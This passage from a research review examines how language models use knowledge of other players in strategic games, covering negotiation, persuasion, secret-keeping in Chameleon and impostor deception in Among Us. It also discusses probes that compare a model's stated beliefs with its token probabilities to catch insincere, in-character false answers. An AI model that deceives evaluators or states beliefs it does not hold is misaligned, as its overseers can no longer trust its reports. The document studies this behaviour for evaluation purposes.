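Scoring the game without asking the model for predictions would measure how well it adapts to its partner, but a bad score has many possible causes. From its score alone, Llama 2 70B Chat would seem not to have noticed that its partner always plays rock. Yet following its own predictions would have removed 0.738 of its 0.857 points of regret, or 86%. The failure was mostly in acting on those predictions, so giving the model more evidence about the partner would be the wrong remedy.

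Likewise, a customer may never mention the second date because it has lost track of the chat and thinks the agent already has the date. If the customer knows the agent doesn't have it, the problem is in planning. Ackerman's room game can distinguish these kinds of failure because it scores models' reports and actions on matching stories.

Testing a model with questions is also enough for some purposes. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when people want a model's insights but plan to make the decisions themselves. A human negotiator could use a model's reliable answers about what the other side has learned, even if the model would negotiate badly.

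### Negotiators who know what the other side wants

Another way to test whether a model uses what it knows is to give it the knowledge directly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for these terms, drawn at random. An informed player also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

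Each of the four conditions had 100 negotiations. In the table, 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the value of a player's ideal deal.

| Who received the other side's preferences | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the buyer changed almost nothing, but informing the seller raised the buyer's result by 0.069, or about three standard errors. The seller's own result fell by 0.044, which is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

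These averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as zero, informing the seller leaves the buyer's average nearly unchanged at about 0.56 and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. But the no-deal rates are uncertain. When neither side was informed, 13% of negotiations failed in the first experiment and only 5% in a second. Either way, there is no sign that the seller gained from knowing what the buyer wanted.

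The players' written reasoning shows that they had not ignored the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each player's beliefs about the other side from that reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were about one of the seller's five most important terms and had the right direction. This test is weaker than a probe about a hidden fact, because the answers were in the informed player's prompt.

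The players' offers also reflected their beliefs. Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. But when players made a concession, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer, and often lost ground. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got essentially the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

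Cosentino and colleagues then required players to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Among informed players, this raised the no-deal rate from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. They conclude that the models can describe a trade but can't fit it into a plan over several turns. Alternatively, a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to please a customer even when it could bargain harder. To test this, an evaluator could give the seller an explicit rule for exploiting the buyer's priorities and see whether the seller follows it.

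### Finding out what a partner knows

The car negotiation is about what a partner wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, which also requires finding out what the partner knows. A persuader and a target each have a preference among three proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the target lacks four pieces of information. To win, the persuader must choose what to disclose so that the target picks the persuader's favourite. The persuader may not lie, and if it tells the target everything, the target chooses another proposal.

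For example, the persuader wants A and the target currently prefers C. The persuader should mention an advantage of A and a disadvantage of C, without mentioning the advantages of B. The right choice depends on what the target already knows and likes. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader is shown this information. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask. The target is a program that answers such questions truthfully and believes every message it receives.

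| | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78% | about 18% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

These success rates come from about 200 games per cell, with 124 human participants. In the revealed condition, o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024, used what it knew about the partner very well, so the gap between knowing and using isn't universal. However, a persuader in this condition can win with one well-chosen message, whereas the car dealers had to plan over many turns.

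In the hidden condition, o1-preview's main mistake was not asking what the target knew and wanted. It disclosed an average of 2.3 pieces of information in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. The language models asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%. Agents in SOTOPIA-TOM had a similar weakness, since most of their inquiry failures were questions they never asked.

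Moore and colleagues also varied the instructions, with 20 games per version. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences hardly helped o1-preview. The model won 60% of games when it saw an example of a winning game and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn, so it could evidently use the answers once it had them.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds that the language models lack. The human results only partly support this. When the target's knowledge and preferences were already on the screen, people asked about them roughly as often as in the hidden condition, and they won no more games. Many people may therefore have asked out of conversational habit. That habit works well in the hidden condition, but it doesn't prove that the person noticed a gap in their own knowledge. A question before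 the first message, such as "Do you know which facts the target has?", would help to distinguish habit from noticing a gap.

### Secrets that come out in discussion

Keeping a secret seems to require less planning, because the player only has to leave something unsaid. In the party game Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they discuss who the Chameleon might be. The other players, called Citizens, have to show one another that they know the word without revealing it, because a Chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing it.

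*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) included this game in a tournament of 22 games for ten models. As Citizens, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as their clue, but their teams often named it in the discussion that followed. Among games where no player's clue had given the word away, GPT-5-mini's team named it in 68% and GPT-4o's team in 96%. In one game, the clues were "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and a GPT-5-mini player explained that they all pointed to rugby.

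The naming mattered. In games without a leaked clue, a caught Chameleon guessed correctly 63% of the time if someone had named the word and 15% if nobody had. With 16 words to choose from, a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time, so the clues alone usually left the word secret. (The comparison isn't perfect, because players may also have given vaguer clues in the games where nobody named the word.)

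A program counted the leaks by searching for the word. The researchers read 40 of the games it flagged. Players had stated or confirmed the word in 36 of them and mentioned it only as one possibility in the other four. If the same proportion held for each model, the rates would fall to about 61% for GPT-5-mini and 86% for GPT-4o. A similar check for Spyfall, in which players hide a location from a spy, confirmed 30 of 32 leaks.

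The researchers didn't ask the models whether the Chameleon knew the word, so the results don't show that the models knew it lacked the word and failed to act on that knowledge. The rules listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, but the prompt never warned Citizens that it would read their messages. A Citizen may have treated the discussion as a private talk among allies, or assumed that the clues had already given the word away. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by asking the model, just before each message, whether the Chameleon knows the word and whether it will see what the Citizen writes next.

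The tournament also gives some evidence for question-based tests. Across the ten models, keeping the secret out of the clues correlated at 0.85 with scores on FANToM, the benchmark about who heard what in a conversation. Its correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were no higher than 0.51. But a test score that predicts behaviour in one part of a game may not predict it in the next. GPT-4o had the highest FANToM score of the ten and still named the secret word in almost every discussion after the clues.

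Larger models from 2025 had trouble even without a discussion. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) studies a four-player version in which the players vote directly after the clues. GPT-5 played the Chameleon in 100 games against each of six models. When GPT-5 also played the other side, the players caught the Chameleon in 64% of games but won none, because the Chameleon guessed the word each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, winning 6% of its games.

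The models' clues were so specific that a team could win far more often by ignoring the secret word. If every player gives the same clue whatever the word is, the Chameleon can copy it, and the team has a one in four chance of voting for the right player. If caught, the Chameleon has to guess at random among 16 words, so the team wins 1/4 × 15/16 ≈ 23% of games.

A strict disclosure record would miss these leaks, but it would catch the ones in SOCIALGYM, where players named the word. Neither study includes a model released in 2026, so it is unclear how much the newest models have improved.

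### Winning without changing anyone's mind

In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or two are impostors who try to kill them unnoticed. During meetings, the players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes AmongUs-X, a benchmark in which every living player states how likely each other player is to be an impostor, once just before each meeting's discussion and again just before the vote.

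The evaluator can then measure deception directly by asking crewmates how much they suspect an impostor. The impostor's score is the average drop in their suspicion during a meeting. If average suspicion rises from 0.30 to 0.41, the score is −0.11.

Mirakhor tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. When each played against copies of itself, every model's average score as an impostor was negative, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. Impostors still won some games, mostly by killing efficiently and surviving.

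In games between different models, the models' ratings based on wins as crewmates correlated at 0.81 with how accurately they identified impostors. Their ratings based on wins as impostors correlated at only 0.22 with success at reducing suspicion, which could be chance with 20 models, and at 0.47 with a measure combining kills and survival. A ranking by wins is therefore a reasonable guide to which models detect impostors well, but a poor guide to which models deceive well.

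The impostors' lies may have had an effect despite the negative scores. A meeting often starts because someone has found a body, and suspicion of a guilty player may rise as witnesses compare notes. A good lie might keep that rise small and still get a negative score. A fairer test would replay the same meeting with the impostor silent and compare the crewmates' answers.

The benchmark also gives the impostors ready-made alibis and rejects messages in which they confess. This makes sense for comparing how well models carry out a deception, but it doesn't test whether they would think of one themselves.

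### Models that act on more than they report

The models discussed so far knew more than they used, but a model can also play better than its predictions would allow. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves, yet its regret was just 0.074 per round. Since a tie adds one point of regret and a loss adds two, it must have won at least 92.6% of the rounds. Following its own predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544 per round.

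Mixtral showed a milder version of this. When it reasoned in writing, it correctly predicted only 33.5% of moves, no better than chance, but it played better than those predictions would have allowed.

An evaluator who relied on questions would have underestimated both models. Their play doesn't prove that they had hidden knowledge of their partner, because a player can do well by repeating whichever move has been winning. DeepSeek's regret rose to 0.906 in rock-paper-scissors against a partner that responded to its moves, although it did very well against such a partner in another game.

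A better test would change only what the partner knows. In the travel game, an evaluator could prepare two transcripts that are identical except that the customer has mentioned the second date in one of them. The model then writes the customer's next message and, in a separate request, answers whether the agent knows the date. Suppose it offers the date only when the agent hasn't been told it, but answers "yes" in both cases. Its messages would then depend on what the agent has been told, even though its answers don't. A fixed habit of offering alternatives couldn't explain why the model offers the date in only one case.

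### Answers that stay in character

A model may also answer falsely because its role rewards concealment. Suppose the customer has falsely told the agent that €400 is the limit, and the evaluator asks whether the agent knows the customer's highest price. A customer who is still bluffing may say, "Yes, it's €400." The evaluator would mark this as a failure to track the agent's knowledge, although the customer may know that the agent has been misled and be answering this way to keep up the lie.

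The control question about the customer's own highest price is a simple safeguard here too. If the customer answers €400 when its instructions set €600, its other answers about the price aren't reliable either. In Among Us games with two impostors, the evaluator can ask one how strongly it suspects the other, because under the rules each learns who its ally is. A very low answer would suggest that the model is being insincere or has forgotten its instructions.

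AmongUs-X includes a more elaborate check. Besides asking players to state their suspicions, it asks, "Is this player the impostor?" and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

suspicion = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Mirakhor expects a model's stated beliefs to agree with its probabilities when it plays a crewmate, because crewmates have no reason to hide their suspicions. When it plays an impostor, the two may differ, because the model can state a false belief to keep up its cover story while its probabilities still favour the truth.

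Mirakhor reports a calibration check for crewmates. In games between different models, both measures closely matched how often the suspected players were impostors. But for most of the open models, only about 2% of the scored predictions concerned a real impostor, so always answering "zero" would also have been off by only about 0.02. More importantly, agreement between the two measures for crewmates doesn't show whether the method can catch an impostor in a lie. Testing that would require comparing the measures for impostors on facts their instructions give them.

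The method works only for eleven of the models, because the companies behind the ten closed ones don't provide these probabilities. A model playing a liar may also favour the lie when choosing its next word, and both measures would then give the same false answer.

An evaluator can get around both limits by varying the reason to lie. The evaluator gives the model the same frozen transcript several times, once with the original role, once with a statement that the opponent will never see the answer, and once with a reward for accuracy. If the answers change, at least some of them depend on more than what the model knows. Huang and colleagues similarly told agents that they were free to disagree with their group, and most of the false answers remained. But those agents were under social pressure and had no secret to protect, so the result may not hold for a bluffing customer or an impostor.
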